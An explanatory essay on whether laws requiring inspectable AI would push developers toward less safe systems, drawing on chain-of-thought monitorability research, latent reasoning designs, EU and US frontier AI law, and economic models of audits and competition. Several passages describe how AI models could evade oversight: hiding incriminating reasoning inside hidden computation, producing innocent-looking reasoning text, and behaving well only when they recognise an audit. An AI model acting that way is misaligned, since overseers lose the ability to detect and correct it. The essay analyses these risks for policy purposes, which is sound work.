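# Would requiring inspectable AI architectures push developers toward less safe systems?

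## What an inspectability mandate is and how one could backfire

An inspectability mandate is a legal duty to build or use artificial intelligence (AI) whose workings people can examine. Such mandates appeal to lawmakers because most modern AI is opaque. Chatbots, image recognition and many credit and medical tools use neural networks, which consist of very large sets of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules a network ends up following. Those rules can't yet be fully worked out from the numbers, so an engineer can see every calculation in the network and still be unable to explain why it turned down a loan.

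Supporters of these mandates expect that people who can see how a system works will catch its errors and misbehaviour sooner. Critics expect firms to offer explanations that comply in form only, redesign products so that the rule no longer applies, or move their most capable work to places the rules don't cover. Similar disputes have arisen over consumer credit, European data protection law and medical-device regulation. In 2026 the dispute extended to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time or those close to them, because some newer designs may do more of their reasoning in ways people can't observe.

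### Four things a rule can demand

People use "inspectable" for at least four different demands, and some bind a developer far more tightly than others.

The strictest demand is for an inherently interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that its own workings are the explanation. A points-based credit score is the standard example. Say an applicant gets 30 points for two years without a missed payment and 20 for three years in the same job, and loses 25 for using more than 80% of a card limit. The lender approves anyone with 40 or more. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 25 and is refused. The points and the cutoff are the whole model, so anyone can work out why the lender refused and see that paying down the card would raise the score to 50.

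A rule can instead require a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an opaque model's output after the fact. Suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network that takes in 300 facts about each applicant, and the network rejects the same person. A second program reruns the network with slightly altered facts, finds that a lower card balance raises the score most, and prints "card balance too high" on the refusal letter. That reason may well be true and useful, but the second program has tested only a few small changes that its author chose, and a different program could give a different reason for the same refusal. The lender has not had to change the network, which is as opaque as before.

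A newer demand is for readable reasoning text. It applies to language models that write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes models that follow instructions planted on a web page and write in their reasoning that they are doing so: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An automated monitor that reads this line can block the transfer.

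Finally, a rule can require companies to give outside examiners access to their models, without requiring any change to the models themselves. An examiner might receive a version of a chatbot without its training to refuse harmful requests, and test whether it can plan a cyberattack that the public version would decline to discuss. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists what the European Union's code of practice counts as adequate access, including the numbers inside the network as it runs, the scores it gives to each possible next word, and its chain of thought. Such access doesn't make an opaque model understandable, but it lets someone with no product to sell check the developer's own account.

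A lender can provide post-hoc explanations without changing its model, but to meet a demand for interpretability it has to build a different one. Evidence about how firms respond to one of these rules therefore may not apply to the others.

### Why models write down their reasoning, and how they could stop

Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, which works on tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token in the text so far into a list of numbers, passes the lists up through a stack of layers, and produces one new token at the top. It then adds that token to the text and runs the whole stack again.

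Within a single run, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the number of layers is fixed. This limits how many sequential computing steps the model can take before it has to write something readable. That limit is called opaque serial depth.

Hard problems need more steps than the ceiling allows. A model can get around this by writing down an intermediate result, which then re-enters at the first layer as part of the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer this is the only way a result from a late layer can reach an early one, so any long enough sequence of steps has to pass through the chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, illustrated this in September 2026 with a model asked for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model writes down 5 and 5, finds that their product is 25,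 goes back, and writes down 3 and 7. A capable model could probably solve a problem that small without writing anything down, but it could not do a long proof or a long break-in to a computer network.

So for hard tasks the transformer has had to use text as its working memory, and people can usually read that text because the model learned from human writing. Future models may not write so readably. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in good English, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the language drifted. Even when the text is readable, the incriminating part of a plan may be short enough to fit inside a single pass through the model's layers, leaving only harmless-looking text on the page. On easy tasks, a model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to, so clean text there is weak evidence that nothing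 is wrong. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's visible reasoning and actions, and Korbak and colleagues call it "fragile" in their paper's subtitle.

Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers instead of in readable words. It would remove the need for text. Developers have a commercial motive to use it. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that plain English is an inefficient medium for a machine, and that a developer that stops using it may get a more capable model.

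Two designs matter here, and commentators often confuse them. A looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, passes its internal state through the same layers more than once before it writes the next token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, which runs its 22 layers twice and so does 44 layers' worth of computing while storing the weights for 22. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, which makes 192. Looping raises the limit on how many hidden steps a model can take in a row but doesn't remove it. A 22-layer model that loops twice can take no more of these steps than an ordinary 44-layer model, and it still writes a chain of thought when a problem needs one. Raschka therefore doubts that looping does much to conceal reasoning, which seems right at two passes but is less convincing at the 64 that one research model allows.

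The other design removes the ceiling. The "full-bandwidth transformer", which researchers described in August 2026, feeds the model's final internal state for one token into the computation of the next, alongside the token itself, so information can return from the top layer to the bottom without being put into words. If each layer counts as one step, the longest hidden sequence in a 22-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens could grow from 22 steps to 22,000. According to Raschka, tests on a one-billion-parameter model found that this feedback shortened the written reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, although the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The experiment did not settle whether the shorter text was also less honest.

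People disagree about how much of this has reached commercial products. Reports about looping in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made that disagreement public in September 2026.

### What the law requires of frontier developers in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most advanced models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. These obligations have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

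Developers can show that they meet the Act by signing the European Commission's (2025) voluntary code of practice. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to test their models, decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead, and file a report that includes a "high-level description" of the model's architecture. They are free to choose the architecture. Transparency into the chain of thought is one of the code's example safety measures, and signatories may pick others instead. Outside evaluators are to receive a model's chains of thought "if available".

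Because of those two words, a developer whose model reasons in latent form, and so has no chain of thought to hand over, breaks no commitment by not providing one. A developer that moves reasoning out of text therefore has slightly less to share under this part of the code. The AI Office could still object that a model nobody can monitor poses an unacceptable risk, but it would have to base that objection on the risk rather than the design.

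California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds similar. All three cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and place the heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue a transparency report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, as do the first parts of the Illinois law, which adds an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and reporting duties. Because the audit examines the company's conduct, an auditor could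 complete it without learning how the model produces its answers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to addressing hidden reasoning in its definition of a reportable incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The framework must also cover the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. A developer needs some way to detect such behavior, but the law lets the developer choose the method.

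None of these laws requires an inspectable architecture. They have no design provision that would stop a frontier developer from building an opaque model, letting its chain of thought become unreadable or switching to latent reasoning. The closest provision is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to be transparent enough by design for users to interpret their output. That duty does not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this sort. Even then, developers will be free to use any kind of model whose output users can interpret.

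Most existing rules are disclosure rules, which require developers to report information. An outcome rule would require a model to achieve a given test result, such as a minimum monitorability score, and an architecture rule would restrict the design itself. Both remain proposals for frontier models, so the claim that a mandate would push developers towards less safe systems is a forecast, and most of the evidence for it has to come from other fields.

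### The links in the backfire claim

An inspectability mandate backfires if it leaves people less safe than they would have been with no rule. A mandate that produces only paperwork fails but doesn't backfire: it costs firms money but leaves safety unchanged. Several conditions must all hold for a mandate to backfire.

Firms would have little reason to evade an inspectability mandate unless keeping a system inspectable meant giving up capability, speed or money. For reasoning models, researchers call this loss the monitorability tax. Raschka reports an estimate from September 2026 that looped models need roughly 7% to 18% less computing to train to the same level of performance. Developers would lose that saving under a ban on looping. The saving would be a poor measure of what they give up to keep reasoning readable, though, because a model that loops twice can still write its reasoning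 down.

For a mandate to backfire, firms must also have a response that is cheaper than doing what the rule intends. The obvious one is formal compliance, which means meeting the wording of a rule without giving the insight it was meant to secure. A lender could put a stock phrase on every refusal letter, and an AI developer could train a model's chain of thought until it reads well. Korbak and colleagues raise this worry about showing users the full chain of thought. Doing so would let users spot problems, but it would also create pressure to make the text "look safe", and they don't recommend for or against it. Firms could also redesign a product so that the rule no longer covers it, as when a firm adds a human signature to an automated decision to escape the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

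A firm can also avoid the rule without leaving the country by keeping the model for its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reviews the European, Californian and New York rules as they stood in January 2026 and finds that all of them cover internal use to some degree. However, the AI Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development, and the two state laws refer to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company without defining the word. The Illinois law has a similar gap because it ties the transparency report to deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no such report, though a large developer must still send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

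Last, the cheaper response must be more dangerous than what the firm would have done with no rule. Arguments for backfire skip this link most often. A stock phrase on a letter does little damage unless a supervisor trusts it and drops some other check. Training a chain of thought to look innocent is worse, because it destroys a warning signal that existed before the rule. Internal use can be worse too. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that comply with any request, can change company code, and can start training new models, with no outside users or researchers to notice when something goes wrong. But the public cannot misuse a model that stays internal. Developers also run powerful models internally for business reasons anyway, so only the additional models that a mandate keeps internal count against it.

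### A worked example of a firm's choice

Suppose a rule requires readable reasoning, and a firm picks the cheapest of three responses. Genuine compliance costs 8 units in lost performance and extra engineering. Complying only formally costs 1 unit, plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Leaving the rule's scope costs 12 units, mostly in lost sales.

| Situation | Real compliance | Formal compliance | Leaving the scope | The firm's choice |
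|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10, detection 20% | 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 12 | Formal compliance |
| Penalty 10, detection 90% | 8 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 12 | Real compliance |
| Real compliance costs 15, penalty 30, detection 90% | 15 | 1 + 27 = 28 | 12 | Leaving the scope |

When enforcement is weak, the firm fakes compliance. If the penalty stays the same but detection improves, the firm switches to complying at a detection rate of 70%, where faking and complying both cost 8. So far, this is the usual argument for funding inspectors.

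The last row shows the case critics have in mind. When real compliance costs 15 and leaving costs 12, no penalty, however large, will make this firm comply. With a penalty of 30, it fakes compliance if the detection rate is below about 37% and leaves if the rate is higher. Stricter enforcement deters faking, but leaving still costs less than complying. Research could help by bringing the cost of real compliance below 12, or lawmakers could raise the cost of leaving, for instance by extending the rule to internal use. If leaving cost 16, the same firm would stay and comply at 15.

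The real numbers for frontier developers are unknown, but some of the penalties are written into law. Each of the three states caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to bear the heavier duties. Europe's 3% of turnover is a much larger threat. Detection is probably the harder problem. A regulator can easily check that a report exists or that a model produces reasoning text, but it is very difficult to check that the text is an accurate record of the model's reasoning. A mandate for readable reasoning could therefore easily start in the first row of the table.

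The table shows how the choice affects the firm but leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the firm in the last row would otherwise have released its opaque model to the public with outside testers examining it, its departure reduces oversight. If it was going to keep the model in-house anyway, the rule changes nothing. A regulator also faces many firms with different costs. A mandate could be a clear success if nine developers comply and one leaves, unless the one that leaves is building the most capable model.

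## The view that mandates backfire

People who hold this view argue that if the most accurate models are also the hardest to understand, a law requiring understandable models makes developers use less accurate ones, which can hurt people. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology-policy think tank, told the US Federal Trade Commission that a self-driving car that is slightly worse at telling a pedestrian from a picture of one on a billboard is more dangerous, no matter how well its decisions can be explained. The think tank called an explainability requirement essentially "a mandate to use less-effective AI", and a ban on AI where the loss of accuracy is unacceptable. In its survey of American internet users, only 25% agreed that a diagnostic app's ability to explain a diagnosis matters more than its accuracy.

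The policy writer Dean Ball gives a reason to expect the trade-off to last. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he describes neural networks as emergent orders, which are systems that nobody designs, such as markets. Training keeps whatever settings predict best, whether or not a person could follow them. A network also has far fewer internal units than there are facts to store, so it packs several concepts into each unit. Researchers have identified tens of millions of concepts inside models such as Claude and GPT-4. Ball admires that work but expects that some of what a network does is something no person will ever be able to explain. He cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who argues that machine learning would probably lose much of its power if it had to stay understandable.

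Ball's conclusion is narrower than the backfire claim. He writes that rules expecting "perfect explainability" are unlikely to age well, but he expects engineers to make these systems fairly, perhaps very, predictable. He doesn't argue that firms will dodge the rules or move away. His essay therefore supports one step in the backfire argument, that inspectability requires giving something up, and supports it best for rules that demand complete understanding. A rule requiring a monitor to catch most misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning would be much less demanding.

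A mandate can have drawbacks and still be worth having, so to show that one does harm overall, critics need to compare its drawbacks with what the regulator gains. Two groups of economists and marketing researchers have built models to make this comparison.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a regulator who oversees a lender's credit-scoring algorithm. The lender wants the most accurate predictions of who will repay, while the regulator has a slightly different goal, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or fewer loans that go bad in a recession. Blattner and colleagues call this difference misalignment.

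The lender's model may have too many parts for the regulator to take in. She sees only a summary of how its scores move with a handful of facts, such as past late payments. (Technically, the summary is a linear regression of the scores on those facts.) She moves first and has two options:

- She can allow only models so simple that the summary captures them completely. She then controls every weight, and the lender has no room to pursue its own aims. Both of them lose whatever accuracy only a complex model can provide.
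- She can allow any model, but dictate what its summary must show. The lender obeys on the facts in the summary and does as it likes with everything else.

One of their illustrations is a company that oversees a hiring manager. Suppose the manager's most accurate score adds 10 points for a college degree and takes off 10 for a gap in the résumé. Women have more gaps, and the company wants to screen out fewer women, so it would take off only 6. If the company allows only a simple score based on degrees, the manager takes off nothing for a gap, which is 6 points away from what the company wants. If it allows the complex score, which uses both, and checks only how degrees count, the manager takes off 10, which is 4 points away, so the company does better with the complex score. If the company wanted to take off only 3 points, the simple score would be 3 points away and the complex one 7, and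 the company should ban the complex one.

Suppose the firm would choose scores *f* and the regulator would choose scores *g*. In general, complex models serve the regulator better when the part of *f* − *g* that her summary misses is smaller, in mean squared terms, than the part of *g* that a simple model misses. The difference *f* − *g* is small when the two sides want nearly the same thing, and a simple model misses a lot of *g* when the best model is complex. When both are true, a ban on complex models is inefficient, because the regulator loses a lot of accuracy to resolve a minor disagreement.

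The hiring example also shows why Blattner and colleagues want audits to target the likely source of misconduct. Suppose half the applicants have degrees and 30% have gaps. Degrees then account for more of the variation in scores, so a tool designed to explain as much of the score as possible would report on degrees. But the company and the manager already agree about degrees. If the audit instead examined how the score treats gaps, the company could set that deduction at 6, leave the rest to the manager, and get exactly the score it wanted. Many popular explanation tools describe a model's overall behaviour, so they are poorly suited to a regulator with a specific concern.

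A simplicity rule can create a conflict between a vendor and its customer. Suppose a vendor builds a diagnostic model from a general sample of patients and sells it to a hospital whose patients are older. Both want the right answer for each patient. A flexible model can be right for old and young patients alike, so the hospital loses nothing by using it. A model limited to one or two facts about each patient has to compromise between the two groups, and the vendor will choose the compromise that suits its own sample. Blattner and colleagues set aside the problem of limited data. In practice, a flexible model may do badly on groups with few patients in the sample, which would give the hospital a reason to worry about that model too.

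### The test on credit card data

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file held 518 variables, and the models predicted who would default within two years. The complex model used boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the audits also covered five. Applicants with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying counted as approved.

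In one version, the regulator wanted to narrow the gap between minority applicants and other applicants. A general audit checked the variables that best summarised repayment, and a targeted audit checked those that best predicted group membership.

| Rule | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender sets the weights | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
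| Simple model, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model with a general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model with a targeted audit | about 0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted audit removed nearly the whole gap and raised the prediction error by about 10%. The regulator's best simple model left a gap of one point and raised the error by 22%. Even the lender would prefer either audit to the simple model.

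Having no rule, though, was only marginally better than the regulator's preferred simple model when Blattner and colleagues scored each outcome by the regulator's own mix of accuracy and equality.

In the other version, the regulator cared about how well the scores would hold up in a downturn. Blattner and colleagues added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently rejected, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad ones. This is a crude picture of a recession, but it gives the lender and regulator something to disagree about. With no rule, the downturn error was 0.1778. A targeted audit cut it to 0.1555, while the best simple model, with weights set by the regulator, only cut it to 0.1752. When the lender set the simple model's weights, the error rose to 0.1959. This is the clearest backfire in the study, because a bare requirement to keep the model simple increased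 the error the regulator wanted to reduce.

The size of these losses depends on how simple the model has to be. Blattner and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear model to all 518 variables, and its error was 0.0959, less than 3% above that of the boosted trees. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from cutting 518 variables to five, not from giving up the opaque method. They found the same pattern when they allowed ten or twenty variables. Nobody can hold 518 weights in their head, but an examiner can look up any one of them, and a mandate that accepted such a model would cause much smaller losses than the table suggests.

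The audits also work partly because, in the study, the summary always comes from the model the lender really uses. A lender that could show the auditor one model and run another would escape the constraint. Blattner and colleagues argue against requiring inherently interpretable models, but they favour a weaker sort of inspectability mandate, in which the regulator designs a post-hoc explanation.

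### When competing firms must explain everything

Competition can change the result. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that sell a product, such as a loan, that relies on an algorithm. Customers differ in how much they value quality, which can include the algorithm's accuracy. They also differ in the kind of explanation that suits them. One rejected applicant may want to know what counted against her, while another may want to know what he would have to change. Each firm offers its own kind of explanation, and customers are worse off when it doesn't suit them. Deeper explanations reduce this loss, and a full explanation removes it.

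A customer's benefit from a firm is θ*q* − *p* − *t*(1 − ξ)*d*, where *q* is quality, θ is how much the customer values quality, and *p* is the price. The variable *d* is the distance between the explanation the customer would like and the one the firm gives, *t* is how strongly that mismatch reduces the benefit, and ξ is the depth of explanation, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The firms choose their explanations first, then quality, then price.

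Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explaining costs firms nothing and does not reduce accuracy. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The two formal arguments for backfire therefore rest on opposite assumptions. Blattner and colleagues' argument requires simple models to be less accurate, while in Mohammadi and colleagues' argument all the harm comes from competition.

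Explaining more makes a firm's product more attractive, but it also makes the two firms more alike. A customer who can get a full explanation anywhere has no reason to stay with the firm whose style she prefers, so the firms have to compete on price. Suppose *t* is 100 and each firm spends 1 on quality per customer in the whole market. If the firms match in quality and explanation depth, each can charge *t*(1 − ξ), the mismatch cost that remains, and each serves half the customers.

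| Depth of explanation | Price | Each firm's revenue | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 96% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 98% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Customers gain from each increase up to 98%, because they get better explanations at lower prices. But a law that requires 100% in order to help customers can leave them worse off, because both firms lose money and leave the market, and customers then have no product.

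It also suggests why firms might stop at a partial explanation when no law applies. Providing the last details would cost them nothing, but it would remove the difference that lets them charge more than cost. With the numbers above, Mohammadi and colleagues' formula for unregulated firms puts the stopping point at 96%. A rule requiring 97% would leave customers better off than no rule, because the price would fall to 3 and both firms would stay in business. Their working paper finds that compulsory explanation generally raises the combined welfare of firms and customers, and that problems arise when lawmakers require a full explanation.

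In the final article, published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues judge policies by what consumers gain. They again find that partial explanation can be an equilibrium and that requiring full explanation can hurt both firms and consumers. Flexible rules do better than full transparency or no regulation. In the university's account of the research, *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Davis describes a less drastic mechanism than firms leaving the market. Consumers may prefer that one or both insurers explain less than everything, because this encourages the insurers to offer better products. The benefit may not reach everyone. In one case in the working paper, only the better firm offers deep explanations, and it improves its product while its weaker rival cuts both quality and price.

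All of this is theory, with no data on real customers. The version in which firms leave the market seems unlikely for most lenders and insurers, because they differ in many ways besides how they explain their decisions. American lenders already have to tell rejected applicants why, and they have stayed in business. But their letters list only a few key factors, and partial explanations like these fare well in the model, so the American example doesn't refute it.

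Whether opacity helps consumers may also depend on how many firms there are. Walter Zhang of the Wharton School, interviewed in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, studies what happens if firms may target customers only with rules that fit in a sentence, such as 10% off for people who live in Philadelphia. Firms lose profit, and customers can lose too if competition had been pushing firms to use their accurate, opaque models to offer better deals. But a monopolist can use the same kind of model to find the most each customer will pay, so a ban on opaque targeting can help its customers. Zhang's findings are a reason not to generalize from either of the formal models to all mandates.

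### Accountability in place of explanation

The Center for Data Innovation would replace a general duty to explain with what it calls algorithmic accountability. Anyone who deploys an algorithm must be able to check that it does what they intended, and must find and correct any harm it causes. They could choose their methods, such as error analysis, tests for bias or, where it helps, explanation. A lender could keep a black-box model if it could show that the model wasn't turning down good borrowers from one neighbourhood.

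The think tank argues that if a decision is important enough to need an explanation, it should need one whether a person or a program makes it. Employers do not have to publish their reasons for rejecting each applicant, and the law addresses discrimination by looking at outcomes. The think tank warned that the GDPR, by covering only programs, invites firms to use people instead. It would keep explanation duties where the law already imposes them on human decisions, as American law does for credit refusals.

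It also argues that outsiders would probably learn little from looking inside. When Reddit disclosed part of the algorithm that ranks its posts, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did. A neural network is likely to be even harder to understand, because Reddit's code was written by people and could be read line by line.

Blattner and colleagues partly agree. They think fines for bad outcomes could improve a lender's behaviour, but they would keep some checks before a model goes into use, because outcomes arrive late and a regulator who sees a wave of defaults can't easily tell a reckless lender from an unlucky one. Two of them return to the timing of such checks in *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024).

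The case for accountability relies heavily on firms' self-interest. A lender that misjudges borrowers loses money, so it has a reason to find its own mistakes. The think tank accepts that this reasoning fails where market forces are weak. Its example is criminal justice, where a court does not lose revenue if a faulty risk score leads it to jail the wrong person. The think tank expects transparency to be among the things that matter there.

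### Harm to outsiders and faults nobody knows about

Market forces are also weak against some of the worst harms frontier models could cause. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer, and its losses don't reduce the developer's sales. By the think tank's own reasoning, the case for transparency is stronger here than in lending.

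The competition model fails here because it includes only firms and their customers. It treats explanation as a feature customers enjoy, one that never reveals a fault, so it leaves out the main reason people want to inspect frontier systems, which is to find faults. Including outsiders also changes how to judge a firm's exit from the market. If a product harms other people more than it benefits its buyers and sellers, withdrawing it is a net gain.

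The model of the regulator and the lender works better, since the regulator can care about anyone's welfare. Its flaw is that it measures success by the average squared error over all cases. Suppose an AI system handles a million requests well and gives real help with a biological weapon in one more. That one failure hardly changes the average error or any summary of average behaviour. An auditor could find the problem by testing for that kind of request, but only if she already knew to look for it.

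The rule for choosing between a ban and an audit also helps little with frontier models. Rare, dangerous behaviour is hard to summarise, which counts against relying on an audit. But no points-based score can hold a conversation or write software, so a ban on complex models would sacrifice nearly everything the developer had built. Blattner and colleagues do not consider the middle course of requiring readable reasoning, so their result doesn't show whether that would do harm.

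In both models, the firm also knows what its system does. A lender that takes too much risk does so because that is profitable. An AI developer's system, by contrast, may pick up a tendency in training that the developer neither chose nor noticed. In the newer version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues remark that a designer who worries about bias in her own algorithm can take the regulator's place and treat the algorithm as the party to control. This extension is sensible, but it removes the basis for their main recommendation, because an audit can't be aimed at the source of the misalignment when nobody knows what that source is.

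A general audit is then the best the designer can do. It can still help, and in the credit data it cut the approval gap from 4.5 points to 0.9. But that gap depended on ordinary facts about borrowing, some of which a general summary was likely to capture. A credit score also treats the same file the same way whether or not an auditor is watching. A system that could recognise an audit might behave well only during the audit, and the auditor's summary would then be accurate for the test but wrong for everyday use.

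Neither model gives the firm the option of moving abroad or keeping its system in-house, so neither can show that a mandate would have those effects. Both also leave out the benefit of inspection to a developer that doesn't fully know what its own system does, which would offset part of the cost of complying. The developer may still invest too little in inspection if most of the harm would fall on other people.

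## The view that mandates make inspectable systems worth building

A developer that bears little of the harm from its mistakes may build an opaque system even when an inspectable one would work as well. Defenders of mandates say this already happens, and that a legal duty would give developers a reason to build inspectable systems even when the market doesn't reward them. The best-known version of the argument concerns the scoring models that courts, hospitals and lenders use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that most of these models don't need to be opaque.

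### Replacing black boxes instead of explaining them

Rudin does not think post-hoc explanations are good enough for decisions such as bail, parole or diagnosis. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be a copy of that model, and people could use the copy instead. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which.

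An explanation can also predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS is probably nonlinear. In that case, race could improve the fit of a linear model even if COMPAS never used it. COMPAS could still be biased, but ProPublica's explanation of its scores may be wrong.

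Opaque models can hide ordinary mistakes too. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the final score has little chance of noticing it. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine, so the network could fail in a hospital with different equipment.

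Rudin expects simple alternatives to exist because many models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well. If this group of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. For instance, a three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin makes this case most strongly for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and past offences.

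Courts keep buying COMPAS anyway, and Rudin blames the business model. A company can charge for a complicated secret score but not much for three rules that fit on a card, and it loses nothing if a typing error keeps someone in prison for an extra year. COMPAS may not be very complicated. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could interpret the model if the company published it. A mandate could make a model like that inspectable without any new research.

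### A rule that applies only when a simple model does as well

For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes that "no black box should be deployed" when an interpretable model performs equally well. Since this would end some licensing income, she suggests paying the creators of interpretable models a lump sum and releasing the models to the public. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

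Her main rule would let a lender keep an opaque model that really was more accurate, so it avoids the losses that Blattner and colleagues found when they limited a lender to five variables. But a regulator would have to decide what counts as equal performance. The lender in that study could keep its opaque model if the rule allowed no margin, but with a margin of 3% it would have to switch to the linear model with all 518 variables, provided the regulator accepted that model as interpretable.

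The main objection is that firms would have little reason to look for a simple model, because a vendor that found an equally accurate one would have to withdraw its own product. Reporting rules have the same weakness, because a vendor can make a half-hearted attempt at a simple model and report that it performed badly. Rudin admits that good interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, which gives the vendor an excuse.

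Other people can do the searching, though. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition asking entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Under her rule, a result like that could force an opaque product off the market, so rivals and universities would have a strong reason to look for one. They would need the data, however. Researchers could test COMPAS because the Florida records were public, but a bank's loan files are not, so a regulator might have to give outsiders access to them.

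Rudin warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work. The rule would have little effect on frontier models because they have no equally capable interpretable alternative. For those models, keeping the written reasoning that developers already have is a more practical aim, though competition makes it difficult.

### Why developers might give up readable reasoning

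Frontier developers broadly agree that readable reasoning helps with safety. In a January 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long problems, at least until other methods give as much insight. But it recommends them only "all else equal", a condition that would not hold for a developer that could get the same performance more cheaply from latent reasoning.

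In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025) call this a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may abandon readable reasoning for fear of losing to a rival that abandons it first. A small game shows how this can happen.

In a simple game, two developers each score 0 if both keep their models' reasoning readable. If only one builds an opaque model, it gains 5 points and its rival loses 5, because the opaque model is cheaper or more capable. If both build opaque models, neither has an advantage. Each opaque model also takes 4 points from both developers, perhaps because an accident with one developer's model damages trust in the whole industry. A lone opaque developer therefore scores 5 − 4 = 1, and its rival scores −5 − 4 = −9. If both are opaque, each loses 4 points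 twice and scores −8.

| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A 0, B 0 | A −9, B 1 |
| A goes opaque | A 1, B −9 | A −8, B −8 |

A does better by going opaque whatever B does. A gets 1 instead of 0 if B stays readable, and −8 instead of −9 if B goes opaque. The same is true for B, so opacity is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Both firms therefore go opaque and lose 8 each, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both had stayed readable.

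Now suppose a law fines each opaque developer 2. A firm that goes opaque alone gets −1 instead of 1, and if both go opaque, each gets −10 instead of −8. Each firm does better by staying readable whatever the other does, so both stay at 0 and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would be enough, because it only has to outweigh what a firm gains by switching. The fine can therefore be much smaller than the harm it prevents.

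The result is worse when B is outside the rule, say in another country. B goes opaque and gets 1. A stays readable, because −9 is better than the −10 it would get after the fine. The rule still halves the number of opaque systems, and the two firms together lose 8 instead of 16. But A is worse off than it would be with no rule, so it will lobby against the rule, and it will move abroad if moving costs less than 1.

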